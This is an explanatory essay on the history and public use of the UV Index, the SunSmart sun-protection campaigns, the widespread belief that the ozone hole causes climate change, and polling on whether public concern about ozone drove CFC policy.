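Canadian scientists set the original UV Index scale from 0 to 10 to fit the values usually found in their country, according to the Government of Canada's *About the UV index*. The United States followed on 28 June 1994 with experimental forecasts for 58 cities. Newton (1994) told National Weather Service users in *Experimental Ultraviolet Index (UVI) Forecasts* that EPA had asked for the forecasts. EPA had produced the skin cancer estimates of 1986 and 1987, and it now wanted to change people's behavior in the sun. EPA official Stephen Seidel called the forecast "a public education tool" in the Los Angeles Times' *New UV Index to Gauge Sun’s Damaging Rays*.

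Experts met in Switzerland in July 1994 to agree on a standard index, and the World Health Organization (WHO) published it in 1995 with three partners, including the United Nations Environment Programme. This is probably why accounts differ on whether WHO adopted the index in 1994 or 1995. Countries still presented it in different ways, so the four organisations set out common categories in WHO's practical guide, *Global Solar UV Index* (2002). Values below 3 are low, 3 to 5 moderate, 6 to 7 high, 8 to 10 very high, and 11 or more extreme. An index of 6 had counted only as moderate in the first American forecasts, according to the National Weather Service's *Experimental Ultraviolet Index Beginning June 28, 1994* (1994).

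WHO and its partners left the scale open at the top because values in the tropics often pass 10. They also gave each category a colour and admitted that the colours had no scientific basis, which was also true of the colours on NASA's ozone maps. Twenty-six countries were using the index by 2004, according to Environment Canada's *Canada updates UV Index improves reporting health information* (2004). More than 100 countries now use it.

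### From sunlight to a number

The index measures how strongly sunlight can burn skin at a given moment. Short ultraviolet wavelengths burn far more than long ones, so the calculation gives each wavelength a weight. Light at 298 nanometres counts in full, while light at 320 nanometres counts for less than a hundredth as much. Adding up the weighted amounts gives the skin-burning power of the sunlight, in watts per square metre of ground. Multiplying by 40 turns this small number into a convenient one:

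UV Index = 40 × skin-burning power

If the power is 0.25 watts per square metre, the index is 40 × 0.25 = 10. One unit of the index is therefore 0.025 watts per square metre, which gives a dose of 90 joules per square metre in an hour.

Ozone enters the calculation because it absorbs most of the wavelengths with the greatest weight. By the amplification rule, a 10 per cent loss of ozone raises an index of 10 as follows:

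10 × 0.9^−1.2 ≈ 11.3

WHO tells forecasters to round the index to the nearest whole number, so the public would see 11 instead of 10. On a day when the index was 3, the same ozone loss would raise it to 3.4, and the published number would still be 3.

Sun height makes a much bigger difference. Sasha Madronich, an American atmospheric scientist, published an approximate formula in 2007 for the index under a clear sky. With rounded exponents, it is:

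UV Index ≈ 12.5 × (sine of the Sun's height)^2.4 × (ozone ÷ 300)^−1.2

The table applies it at a latitude of 48 degrees, about that of Munich or Seattle. Every row except the second assumes 300 Dobson units of ozone. The cloud figure comes from a forecasting paper, hosted by the satellite-data service TEMIS, that puts the effect of an unbroken cloud layer at 50 to 60 per cent. The altitude figure comes from WHO's guide.

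| Conditions | UV Index |
|---|---|
| Midsummer, solar noon, clear sky | 10 |
| The same, with 10 per cent less ozone | 11 |
| The same, 1,000 metres higher up | 11 |
| The same, under unbroken cloud | 4 to 5 |
| Midsummer, four hours after solar noon, clear sky | 4 |
| Spring or autumn equinox, solar noon, clear sky | 5 |
| Midwinter, solar noon, clear sky | 1 |

Real summer values at this latitude are usually a little lower, because haze blocks some of the light and June ozone is often above 300 units. Forecasters therefore use more detailed methods. For example, *Calculation of UVI for Smartphone Apps 2026* (2026), from the New Zealand research institute NIWA, starts with the Sun's height and forecast ozone, then corrects for altitude, haze and the changing distance between the Earth and the Sun.

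Climbing 1,000 metres exposes a person to about as much extra ultraviolet as losing 8 or 9 per cent of the ozone overhead would. Going out at four in the afternoon instead of noon avoids far more ultraviolet than ozone loss ever added outside the polar regions. The index is therefore good for teaching people when the Sun is dangerous, but it is a poor measure of the state of the ozone layer.

Recent European measurements could mislead someone who used the UV Index to track ozone loss. Piacente (2026), in *Más Sol, más radiación ultravioleta*, reports a study of skin-burning ultraviolet at 40 stations from 2013 to 2022. It rose significantly at 26 of them, by an average of 1.2 per cent a year. Over nine years that comes to about 11 per cent, as much as a 9 per cent ozone loss would cause. But the main reason was less cloud, and ozone played a secondary part, as in the longer European rise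 since 1995.

Single records are also hard to interpret. On 25 June 2026, the UV Index reached 8.9 in Haapsalu, on the Estonian coast, the highest value ever measured in the country. The researcher Margit Aun explained in ERR News' *Highest UV index reading in Estonia recorded in Haapsalu* (2026) that bright clouds near the Sun can scatter extra ultraviolet down to the ground. Very clean air and fairly thin ozone may also have contributed.

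Forecasters can show how ozone affects the UV Index. Environment Canada has published live graphs that plot the measured UV Index beside the value expected under a clear sky with normal, pre-1980 ozone. On a clear day, the gap between the lines shows the effect of ozone loss. But this takes a graph and an explanation, and a weather presenter usually has time for only one number.

### Australian campaigns

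Australians heard about sun protection before scientists found the ozone hole. In 1981, the cancer charity now called Cancer Council Victoria launched "Slip! Slop! Slap!", a campaign in which a cartoon seagull called Sid told television viewers to slip on a shirt, slop on sunscreen and slap on a hat. Even without ozone loss, Australia had reason to campaign, because it has strong sunlight, a mostly fair-skinned population and the highest rate of melanoma in the world. WHO later borrowed the slogan for its guide.

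In 1988 the charity and the state of Victoria expanded the work into a permanent programme, SunSmart. It combined advertising with changes in places where people spend time outdoors, especially schools. *The extent of public awareness and use of the Global Solar UV* (Kaiser, Pfahlberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that 90 per cent of primary schools and 97 per cent of early childhood services in Victoria now have written sun-protection policies. Many Australian schools have a "no hat, no play" rule, which works even for children who have never thought about ultraviolet light.

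The psychologist David Hill and his colleagues published one of the best early evaluations of sun-safety campaigns in 1993. Over three summers, from 1988 to 1990, they telephoned 4,428 adults in Melbourne on Mondays and asked about the weekend just past, which made the answers more reliable than asking about general habits would have. The share who had been sunburnt fell from 11 to 7 per cent, even after the researchers allowed for the weather. Hat wearing rose from 19 to 29 per cent and sunscreen use from 12 to 21 per cent.

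The survey had no comparison city without the campaign, so it could not separate SunSmart's effect from that of other messages Australians were hearing. Ozone coverage in the American and West German press was heaviest around those summers, and Australians were probably hearing about the hole too. Fear of ozone loss may have led some of them to wear hats. A later study led by Suzanne Dobbinson gives better evidence for the campaign. It combined nine Melbourne surveys of 11,589 adults in total, conducted from 1987 to 2002, and found that people protected themselves more when there had been more SunSmart advertising on television. Most of the improvement came before the mid-1990s.

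Any effect on melanoma rates takes longer to appear, and the trend differs by age. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare reported in 2016 that the rate among people under 40 had fallen from about 13 cases per 100,000 in 2002 to about 9, while the rate among older people had kept rising. This is consistent with the campaigns having worked, because people under 40 grew up with them, while older people had much of their childhood sun exposure before the campaigns began. But young Australians also spend more time indoors than their parents did, and more of them have darker-skinned parents. Both changes would lower melanoma rates even without a campaign.

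The evidence that the recommended behaviour protects people is stronger. *Review of the Global Solar UV Index 2015 Workshop Report* (Gies, van Deventer and colleagues, 2017) describes the only randomised trial of sunscreen with long-term follow-up, which took place in Queensland. People assigned to use sunscreen regularly developed squamous cell cancer at about two-thirds the rate of the comparison group. They had half as many melanomas, although the margin of error just included no effect. Their rate of basal cell cancer was no lower.

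Gies and colleagues also give the most widely used figure for SunSmart's success, which is that it prevented 43,000 skin cancers in Victoria between 1988 and 2010, or about 2,000 a year. Like the American totals for the Montreal Protocol, this is an estimate based on a comparison with a world in which nobody acted. Craig Sinclair of Cancer Council Victoria co-wrote the economic evaluation it comes from.

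### Who knows the number and who uses it

Kaiser and colleagues combined the results of 39 studies of public awareness and use of the index. Nearly everyone in Australia had heard of it, but few people anywhere knew its value on a given day.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Had heard of the index, Australia | 91 per cent |
| Had heard of it, all regions | 48 per cent |
| Knew or had noticed the day's value, Australia | 6 per cent |
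| Knew or had noticed it, all regions | 9 per cent |
| Used it for sun protection, Australian studies | 8 to 13 per cent |

In a survey in Perth in January 2005, in midsummer, 16 of 404 people said they were aware of that day's UV forecast, and two could give the right number. In Denmark 92 per cent of people had heard of the index, but Gies and colleagues report that they protected themselves no better than those who had not. *The Role of the Global Solar UV Index for Sun Protection* (Gefeller, Mathes and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 436 kindergarten directors in southern Germany, fewer than one in ten of whom adjusted sun protection to the daily value.

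In September 1995, a little over a year after the UV Index launched in the United States, a quarter of 700 Americans surveyed said they had used it to decide when to tan. Kaiser and colleagues group this answer with use for sun protection, but some of those people may have been looking for the strongest sun, which is the opposite of what the index was meant for.

Two earlier reviews reached similar conclusions. In 2012 Italia and Rehfuess examined 25 studies and found that the index had not improved sun protection or reduced exposure among the general public. Heckman and colleagues later reviewed 31 studies, also looking at whether people understood the index, and the results were no better. Many people still judge ultraviolet levels by heat, although the index can be very high on a cool, clear day in late spring. The evidence is poor, though. Kaiser and colleagues found that only two of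 the 14 studies on using the index for sun protection had a low risk of bias, and most studies were single surveys that cannot show what people would have done without the index.

Daily use is also a stricter test of the index than it seems, because some people don't need to check it every day. The midday index in an Australian summer is regularly above 12, so a person in Perth who always wears a hat in January gains nothing by checking whether it is 12 or 13. South African broadcasters dropped the index after ten years partly because the values hardly changed. The index is most useful in temperate countries in spring and autumn, when it crosses 3 but people still associate danger with hot weather.

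### Arguments about the threshold of 3

WHO reviewed the index at a workshop in Melbourne in December 2015, where participants decided that evidence from human health studies was too limited to justify revising it. WHO's website still listed the 2002 guide in May 2026, and the following month WHO published an infographic, *Check the UV index before you go out* (2026). A more visible innovation was the SunSmart Global UV app, which WHO launched with other international bodies in 2022 and updated in 2024.

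The main scientific dispute is over the advice that people need no protection when the index is below 3. The index measures intensity, but harm may depend on the total dose. Each point on the index equals 90 joules per square metre per hour, so one hour at an index of 10 gives the same dose as five hours at an index of 2. In a 2026 experiment in Australia, biopsies showed DNA damage whether people received a given dose quickly or slowly, according to Xinhua's *Study finds no "safe" time for unprotected sun exposure* (2026). The researchers also found signs of harm from doses too small to redden the skin. In the United States, the Skin Cancer Foundation already recommends protection whatever the index, and it repeated this advice when it announced a partnership with AccuWeather, a commercial forecaster.

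But healthy skin repairs most DNA damage, so the damage does not always lead to cancer. People also need some ultraviolet to make vitamin D. Lowering the threshold would be even less practical near the equator. Karponis and Bismpos (2026), in *Towards a pragmatic message on optimizing sun exposure*, ask whether British advice to avoid unprotected exposure at 3 or above makes sense in parts of Peru and Bolivia, where the index never falls below 3. Most people there also have darker skin than the Canadians for whom scientists designed the scale.

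### A collective problem and a personal routine

The communication scholar Chris Russill makes a more political criticism in "Forecast earth: hole, index, alert" (2013). He examines the ozone hole, the UV Index and automated hazard alerts as successive ways of turning sunlight into data about an environmental threat. He argues that systems for observing the Earth also influence how societies take precautions and deal with industrial change. Applied to the index, the argument is that a collective problem became one for individuals to manage. Forecasters advised people each day on how to dress, although CFC manufacturers had caused the ozone loss and governments could stop it.

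Official advice gives this argument some support. In a brochure, Environment Canada lists rules about shade, clothing and sunscreen, and promises that people who follow them "won't have to worry about UV". In its guide, WHO attributes the rise in skin cancer since the early 1970s to "personal habits" and the fashion for tanning. Five years before the index, Americans had laughed at Donald Hodel for reportedly suggesting hats and sunglasses, but hardly anyone objected when governments began giving much the same advice every day.

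Unlike Hodel's suggestion, which had looked like an alternative to a treaty, the index arrived when the treaty was already in force. Six months after Canada launched it, governments brought forward the deadline for ending CFC production. Ozone would still take decades to recover, and the treaty could not protect people's skin in the meantime. Doctors also had good reason to talk about habits, because most skin cancer has nothing to do with ozone loss. According to Time's *Hats On!*, about one in six Americans would have developed skin cancer during their lives even without any damage to the atmosphere. A campaign that blamed CFCs would have misled people about their main risk.

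SunSmart also shows that sun protection need not be left to individuals. A school that plants trees or moves sports to the morning protects children who have never heard of the index. The criticism applies better to weather forecasts that give only the index number, with no mention of CFCs.

Most surveys found that fewer than one person in ten knew the day's UV Index value, so the daily forecast probably did little to protect people from the sun or to make them less interested in regulating CFCs.

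## Why many people think the ozone hole causes climate change

Many people think the ozone hole causes climate change by letting in extra heat from the Sun. People make a related mistake when they judge ultraviolet light by how hot the day feels, which confuses two parts of sunlight. In fact, the planet is warming because carbon dioxide and other gases, mainly from burning coal, oil and gas, slow the escape of heat into space.

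### What ozone loss does to the temperature

UV-B makes up well under 1 per cent of the energy in sunlight at the ground. Even if a 10 per cent loss of ozone raised all UV-B by 13 per cent, the ground would receive at most about 0.1 per cent more energy. Ozone is also a greenhouse gas, so losing some of it lets more heat escape, and this cooling outweighs the warming from the extra UV-B. In 2005 RealClimate estimated that ozone loss in the stratosphere had a slight overall cooling effect of 0.15 watts per square metre. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, gave a smaller best estimate of 0.05 in 2013.

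The CFCs that made the ozone hole do help to warm the planet, though the hole itself does not. RealClimate puts their warming effect at 0.34 watts per square metre since 1850, about a fifth of carbon dioxide's at the time.

Climate change also affects ozone. Carbon dioxide warms the lower atmosphere but cools the stratosphere, and colder air over the poles forms more of the clouds that help chlorine destroy ozone. HFCs, which replaced some uses of CFCs, don't deplete ozone but do trap heat, and in 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut them as well. News reports can now truthfully describe the ozone treaty as a way of slowing climate change, which must make the two problems harder to tell apart.

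### Interviews in New Jersey

*American Lay Conceptions of Global Warming*, by the anthropologist Kempton, describes 14 interviews from around 1989, including two trials. Kempton and an assistant found most of the people by ringing doorbells in Hamilton Township, New Jersey. They asked open questions, gave a short talk on global warming about as detailed as a news-magazine article, and then asked for reactions. Ten of the 12 people in the main group had heard of the greenhouse effect. The most common mistake was to think the greenhouse effect was part of ozone loss or a result of it.

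A man Kempton calls Wilbur, who had a ninth-grade education, shows how the mistake leads to the wrong remedy. Asked about the greenhouse effect, he wondered if that was "the ozone layer". He connected it with the previous year's hot spell, and then with the gases in pressurised cans, but could not understand why the following year had been less hot. His account was the familiar ozone story with hot weather in place of skin cancer. Anyone who accepted it would try to cool the planet by giving up spray cans, although American sprays had contained almost no CFCs for a decade.

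Ellen, a college graduate who took part in a trial interview, made the same mistake with less serious consequences. She said that burning fossil fuels was changing the climate by making the ozone layer disappear. Although she had the mechanism wrong, she correctly identified fossil fuels as the cause, so her explanation still implied that burning less fuel would help.

One interviewee, John, had never heard of the greenhouse effect. The interviewers mentioned it to him about eight times, and mentioned ozone only once, to say they would not discuss it. When they then asked about cars that did not add to the greenhouse effect, he replied that companies had already changed petrol to "cut down the ozone effect". He may have been thinking of city smog, which also contains ozone. Kempton concluded that most people had learned of the greenhouse effect as part of the ozone problem, "the closest model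 available". His small sample is good evidence of how people reasoned, but not of how common that reasoning was.

### From Pittsburgh to Spain

Bostrom, Morgan and colleagues (1994) found the same confusion in their own interviews for *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?* Interviewees often named spray cans as a main cause of warming and skin cancer as one of its effects, and seemed unaware that the United States had banned non-essential uses of CFCs. In the second part of the study, Read, Bostrom and colleagues (1994) used the interview answers to write a questionnaire, which they gave to two groups of well-educated people recruited for convenience. These respondents had little idea that carbon dioxide would be the main cause of any large warming.

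Researchers gave that 1992 questionnaire to a similarly educated group in 2009. *Now What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?* (Reynolds, Bostrom and colleagues, 2010) reports that by 2009 people rarely mentioned ozone loss as a cause of warming and were far more likely than in 1992 to bring up energy use. The mistake seemed to be disappearing, at least among educated Americans.

A 2010 national survey of about 2,000 American adults, by Yale's Project on Climate Change Communication, produced a very different result. In that survey, 73 per cent thought the ozone hole contributed at least a little to warming, according to Skeptical Science's *75% of Americans want to see climate change taught in schools*. The Yale sample included people with much less education, but the form of the question probably matters too. People listing causes from memory may not think of ozone, but may find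 it plausible when an interviewer suggests it. The 2009 result shows that ozone was no longer the first cause educated people thought of, but it doesn't show that they had rejected the idea.

*The media and public understanding of climate change*, by Hargreaves, Lewis and Speers, reports British surveys from 2002 that asked how greenhouse gases affect the climate. Few people chose the correct answer, that the gases stop heat escaping, even though it was one of the options. More than three times as many chose the answer that the gases thin the ozone layer. Among people with a school qualification in science, 24 per cent answered correctly.

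In Spain the belief became more common. *Is There a Hole in the Ozone Layer of Your Climate Change?* (Meira Cartea, 2016) reports that 59 per cent of Spaniards in 2000 thought it completely or probably true that climate change is a consequence of the ozone hole. By 2013 the figure was 71.1 per cent, based on home interviews with 1,300 adults. The article's summary gives the figure as eight in ten, but its survey data support seven. The survey figures may be somewhat high because people tend to agree with statements an interviewer reads out. A different organisation ran the 2000 survey, so part of the increase may come from a change of method, but there is no sign that the belief was fading.

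The newest national figure comes from an October 2022 survey of 1,055 American teenagers, aged 14 to 18, by the research centre of the newspaper *Education Week*. *Teens Know Climate Change Is Real* (Will and Prothero, 2022) reports that 46 per cent said the ozone hole created by gases from spray cans and refrigerators contributes significantly to global warming. The wording is a little unfair, since a teenager who knew that those gases trap heat might reasonably agree. In the same survey, 79 per cent said that humans are the main cause of climate change, so at least a quarter must have held both views.

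No later national survey seems to have published a figure for ozone. *A new survey on climate change awareness among American teenagers* (Branch, 2025) reports that the same centre questioned 1,017 teenagers in January 2025 for a project of the Aspen Institute, and that 54 per cent chose greenhouse gases from human activity as the biggest contributor to climate change. For ozone, the *2025 Youth Climate Literacy Snapshot* (This Is Planet Ed, 2025) repeats the 46 per cent from 2022.

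### Why the mistake is easy to make

The image of a hole in a shield makes it easy to think that the ozone hole warms the Earth. If the ozone layer protects people from the Sun, a hole in it should let in more sunshine, and sunshine is warm. In *Misconception Monday*, a column from the American National Center for Science Education, Mark McCaffrey writes that the idea "seems like a no-brainer".

The real mechanism of warming is harder to picture. Sunlight passes through the air fairly easily and warms the ground, which gives off infrared. Greenhouse gases absorb the infrared and send it out again in all directions, including back down. This warms the planet by slowing the escape of heat rather than by letting more sunlight in. A hole in the roof of a real greenhouse would cool the plants, but people who combine the images of the ozone hole and the greenhouse rarely seem to notice this.

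Most of the public had also heard of ozone loss before climate change became a regular subject of news. Meira Cartea argues that people understand a new problem by reusing parts of one they already know. From ozone loss, they could reuse the ideas of gases from human activity, a damaged atmosphere and dangerous sunlight. They carried over the risk of cancer too, and he reports that many Spaniards consider cancer the main health threat from climate change.

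News reports encouraged this belief without stating it. Hargreaves and colleagues found no claim in the British coverage they studied that the ozone hole causes warming, but they did find reports that named the two problems together, such as an ITV item of March 2002 about a satellite that would study both. That month, a *Daily Mirror* article about global warming described cities sending smoke "up into the ozone layer". The researchers think that people who only half follow the news remember which things it mentions together, and later assume that one causes the other. Four in ten newspaper articles on climate change mentioned greenhouse gases, but few explained what the gases do, so readers had to come up with their own explanation of the warming.

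Schools sometimes also taught ozone loss and climate change together. McCaffrey recalls teaching environmental science at a community college from a 36-chapter textbook that put both subjects into one of the last chapters, and he had 20 minutes to cover them. British schools may have improved by 2002, because graduates aged 18 to 25 did much better than other people on the greenhouse question, with 37 per cent answering correctly.

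### Attempts to correct it

Kempton suggested telling people that cars and home heating have more to do with warming than spray cans do. This would correct their idea of how to reduce warming without requiring them to learn the chemistry, although they could accept it and still believe that the ozone hole causes warming.

A more ambitious approach is to give people a different picture. FrameWorks Institute's *Heat-Trapping Blanket*, a guide for people who explain climate change to the public, recommends saying that carbon dioxide from burning fuel builds up like a blanket around the Earth. Burning more fuel thickens the blanket, which traps more heat. The guide lists "It's About the Ozone, Isn't It?" among the habits of thought that the image should displace. A blanket has an advantage over a greenhouse because people know that a blanket keeps them warm and that a hole in it would make them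 colder. However, the guide gives no test results. McCaffrey calls the comparison convenient but scientifically flawed, and some listeners might take the blanket to be the ozone layer. In the Yale survey, 24 per cent of the Americans most worried about climate change said that "the greenhouse effect" meant the ozone layer.

Better evidence supports explaining the mechanism in full. In 2016 Michael Ranney and Dav Clark reported experiments in which students read a 400-word account of how greenhouse gases trap heat. Afterwards the students understood the process better and were more inclined to accept that humans are warming the planet. The experiments were not designed to test whether readers stopped blaming the ozone hole for climate change, and students given a text to read pay more attention than people half listening to the news.

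Teachers also disagree about whether to mention the mistake at all. Ann Reid, who then ran the National Center for Science Education, told Will and Prothero never to restate a misconception, because doing so reinforces it. McCaffrey's column for the same organisation prints the misconception in full and then corrects it. Later research mostly supports McCaffrey's approach. *The Debunking Handbook* (2020), by a group of misinformation researchers, concludes that repeating a myth while correcting it rarely strengthens it.

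### Whether the confusion did harm

The clearest harm from this confusion is that people support a remedy that does not work. On Wisconsin's *Climate 101* reports that nearly 70 per cent of Americans in the Yale survey said banning aerosol cans would reduce global warming.

| Group | Ozone hole is a significant cause | Spray cans are a significant cause | Banning spray cans would reduce warming |
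|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 63% | 49% | 39% |
| Concerned | 49% | 36% | 23% |
| Cautious | 32% | 20% | 13% |
| Disengaged | 12% | 9% | 3% |
| Doubtful | 6% | 7% | 4% |
| Dismissive | 7% | 5% | 1% |

The last column cannot add up to nearly 70 per cent of the country. It probably includes only people who expected a ban to help a lot, while the higher figure also includes those who expected it to help a little.

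In every group, fewer people expected a ban on spray cans to help than blamed the ozone hole for warming, so many held the mistaken theory without concluding that a ban would work. Among the Alarmed, 86 per cent said that cars and trucks contribute substantially to warming, and 89 per cent called renewable energy an important solution. Most of them therefore knew about the remedies that matter, even if they also believed in banning spray cans. They were better placed than Wilbur, who could think of nothing except the cans.

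In the table, the people most likely to believe that the ozone hole causes climate change were also the most worried about climate change. The confusion may have been useful if fear of the hole carried over to the climate, since somebody who expects warming to cause skin cancer has an extra, if mistaken, reason to want it stopped. But the figures fit equally well if people who are alarmed about climate change tend to say yes to any cause that sounds like pollution, while people who think there is no problem say no to all of them. Only 10 per cent of the Dismissive blamed cars and trucks, so their rejection of the ozone hole as a cause is little evidence that they understood the science. They were, however, more likely than the Alarmed to say correctly what the greenhouse effect is, by 79 per cent to 66.

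An experiment could separate these explanations by correcting the mistake for some people and testing whether they worried less afterwards. The closest existing evidence is from Ranney and Clark, whose results suggest that people can learn the real mechanism of climate change without becoming less concerned about it.

Hargreaves and colleagues suggest that the technical error may matter little, since people are right that industry causes both problems. Kempton disagreed. He thought voters needed some understanding to keep politicians honest. His example was the American government of 1990, which had announced a large tree-planting programme but was doing nothing about energy use. People who think of climate change as general damage to the atmosphere cannot tell that planting trees would help less than cutting energy use. The same mistake could mislead people today if they hear that the ozone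 hole is healing and conclude that warming will soon stop.

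## Did public concern change policy?

Many accounts of the Montreal Protocol treat public worry as its cause. NatCen (2023), a British social research institute, writes of concern about acid rain and the ozone layer "leading to major international agreements such as the Montreal Protocol". Polls can be used to check whether worry came before policy, but there were several policy decisions, and people knew different things at the time of each. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, governments agreed in the 1987 treaty to halve CFC use, and in London in 1990 they agreed to end production.

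### What pollsters asked, and when

Kasperson reports in *Climate Change, The Media, and Public Awareness* that when pollsters asked Americans in 1983, 1984 and 1985 which environmental problems concerned them, air pollution topped the list and ozone depletion did not appear on it. American public opinion can hardly have been responsible, then, for the Vienna Convention, which 20 countries signed in March 1985. The convention committed them to cooperate on ozone research but did not limit any chemicals.

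Pollsters later asked about ozone directly. Kasperson reports the result of a national Roper poll from the winter after the treaty. Starting in May 1989, Gallup read Americans a list of environmental problems and asked whether they personally worried about each one a great deal, a fair amount, only a little or not at all. The table *Comparing perceptions of risk*, which compares expert and public priorities, adds a British poll and another American one. *Waiting for a Signal* (Immerwahr, 1999) includes a 1997 result from a different polling firm.

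| Date | Decision or event | Poll result on ozone loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1983–1985 | Vienna Convention (March 1985) | US: absent from the concerns people named |
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol | |
| December 1987–January 1988 | | US: 47% call it "very serious" |
| March 1988 | Ozone Trends Panel; DuPont promises to stop making CFCs | |
| May 1989 | | US: 51% worry "a great deal"; UK: 56% "very worried" |
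| March 1990 | | US: 60% call it "very serious" |
| April 1990 | | US: 43% worry "a great deal" |
| June 1990 | London: phase-out by 2000 | |
| April 1991 | | US: 49% worry "a great deal" |
| November 1992 | Copenhagen: phase-out by 1996 | |
| October 1997 | | US: 33% worry "a great deal" |
| November 1997 | | US: 40% worry "a great deal" (different firm) |
| April 2000 | | US: 49% worry "a great deal" |

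All the high figures date from after September 1987. The 47 per cent of Americans whom Roper found concerned in December may have felt the same in August, before governments adopted the treaty, but these polls cannot show that alarm came first. The London agreement does fit the order in the popular account, because figures were high in both Britain and the United States during the year before it.

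Small changes in the series mean little. In the spring of 1990, 60 per cent of Americans called ozone loss very serious, but a month later only 43 per cent said they worried about it a great deal, probably because it is easier to call a problem serious than to admit to worrying about it. The time of year may matter too. Between mid-March and mid-April 1999, as Earth Day approached, worry about global warming rose from 28 to 34 per cent, and worry about toxic waste from 55 to 63. The May 1989 poll came six weeks after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska, which Gallup thinks raised concern about the environment in general. Leaving small changes aside, American worry about ozone was roughly level from 1989 to 1991, lower in 1997 and high again by 2000.

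Opinion in Northern Ireland was similar in 1990, when 48 per cent of people in ARK's *Northern Ireland Social Attitudes Survey* were very concerned about the thinning of the ozone layer, with almost no difference between men and women. Australians lost interest faster than Americans. According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian Social Trends, 1998*, the share concerned about ozone fell from 29 per cent in 1992 to 11 per cent in 1996, a bigger drop than for any other environmental problem. Some may have thought the treaty had solved the problem.

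### How much of the worry was about ozone

Americans became more worried about the environment in general during these years. Dunlap and Scarce (1991), in *Environmental problems and protection*, reviewed a wide range of national polls and found that support for environmental protection had risen substantially. In Gallup's polls, the share who would put the environment before economic growth rose from 61 per cent in 1984 to 71 per cent in 1990. According to Kasperson, the firm Cambridge Reports found that between 1987 and 1989 Americans also became more likely to see environmental problems of all kinds as a direct risk to their health. Concern about ozone would probably have grown somewhat even without the ozone hole or a cancer warning.

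One way to estimate what was special about ozone is to compare it with global warming, another invisible, worldwide problem. In Gallup's polls, the share of people who worried a great deal was higher for ozone than for global warming by 16 percentage points in 1989, 13 or 14 in the next two years, and 9 or 10 from 1997 to 2000. Roper had found a 14-point gap over the winter of 1987 to 1988. Many people thought the two were the same problem, so the ozone message may have had a larger effect than these gaps suggest. Even so, fewer people worried a great deal about ozone than about pollution they could see and smell. In 1989, the share was 51 per cent for ozone, 63 per cent for air pollution and 72 per cent for polluted rivers and lakes.

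These figures moderately support the first link in the popular account, that the message made people concerned. The evidence for the second link, that concern led to support for controls, is weaker because the poll questions were so general. The Archive of Market and Social Research describes a British poll of July 1990 in which 86 per cent agreed that there was an "urgent need for worldwide action on environmental problems". In 1992, 68 per cent of Americans told Gallup that their government was doing too little to protect the environment. Neither question mentioned CFCs or the cost of replacing them.

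The best evidence that ozone worry led to support for controls comes from the 1970s, when Americans changed what they bought. Worldwide releases of the gases had been growing by about 10 per cent a year, according to the research institute Resources for the Future, but fell by about 15 per cent from 1974 to 1975. The whole fall took place in the United States, and the institute attributed it to bad publicity. Compared with continued growth, releases were lower by:

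1 − 0.85 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.23, or 23 per cent

The recession of those years probably explains some of the shortfall. Even so, of the three decisions, only this one came after people had measurably changed their behaviour. People had been buying fewer spray cans for more than a year when American agencies proposed a phase-out in October 1976. The CPSC, the consumer-safety regulator, said the warning labels ordered in 1977 were meant to encourage people to cut back voluntarily while the ban took effect.

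### Ungar's explanation: shields and rays

Sheldon Ungar, a Canadian sociologist, tried to explain why ozone loss caught the public's attention and climate change did not, even though scientists described both in equally dire terms. In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), he began with what he called the knowledge-ignorance paradox. As specialists learn more, everyone else becomes ignorant of more, because nobody can follow every field. Most people therefore ignore most science, and society accepts this as normal. They will learn about a scientific problem only if they have a reason to and can understand it using what they already know.

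A bridging metaphor helps people understand a scientific claim by tying it to a familiar image. For ozone, the image was a shield with a hole that lets lethal rays bombard the Earth, which a person could follow without knowing what ozone is. Ungar called this a "penetration" metaphor and connected it with *Star Wars* and the shields of the starship *Enterprise*, in a passage reprinted in the magazine The New American. Vice, retelling his theory, wrote that everyone knows what happens to a spaceship when its shields go down.

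People have a reason to learn when they face what Ungar called a hot crisis, a danger that feels immediate, concrete and relevant to daily life. Ozone loss affected decisions about whether to sunbathe, which deodorant to buy and whether to let children play outside at noon. Ungar later added a third element, a "cultural whirlwind", a rapid series of often surprising events that people talk about and act on in many settings at once. Within a few years the public heard about the hole, the treaty, the new spray cans and the Arctic warning, so there was usually something new to discuss.

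Global warming nearly became a hot crisis in the summer of 1988, when heat and drought struck North America, but the alarm faded when the weather changed. Ungar argued that warming had no comparable metaphor, since a greenhouse is a pleasant place where plants grow, and that its science was too complicated to fit into one. Warming also gave people little to do or talk about from week to week. He thought these disadvantages outweighed the strange weather and scientific warnings that should have raised public concern.

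The poll figures support Ungar's claim that ozone worried people more, though the difference of 9 to 16 points is smaller than his contrast suggests. His theory is also hard to test because he compared only two problems, which differed in many other ways. A problem doesn't seem to need all three elements, since Americans stopped buying sprays in 1975, when there was no hole. The image of a shield was available before the treaty, at least to readers of the EPA's magazine, which published Rowland's article "A Threat to Earth's Protective Shield" in December 1986 (EPA Journal, 1986). But most of the events in the whirlwind took place after the treaty was signed in September 1987. Ungar's theory therefore explains public concern in the years around the London agreement better than it explains the original treaty.

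### Solomon's three tests

Susan Solomon, who led the 1986 expedition to find the cause of the ozone hole, teaches her students that people act on an environmental problem if it is personal, perceptible and practical to solve. In an interview for *How The Ozone Hole Can Help Us Communicate Climate Change* (Moritz, 2019), she said that skin cancer made ozone loss personal, satellite pictures made it perceptible, and nothing could be more practical than buying a roll-on deodorant. She thought that climate change had been harder to perceive because it is "a matter of statistics", but that extreme weather was making it more personal.

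Solomon uses "practical" to mean two different things. Shoppers can choose another deodorant, and manufacturers can replace a chemical without customers needing to notice. As an example of the second, she pointed out that most people don't care which chemical is in their refrigerator as long as it keeps food cold. The treaty needed this second kind of change, especially in the United States, where hardly any ordinary sprays contained CFCs by 1987. Solomon told Moritz that hairspray and deodorant were the main uses of CFCs "at that time", which was true in the mid-1970s but no longer true in the United States when the treaty was adopted.

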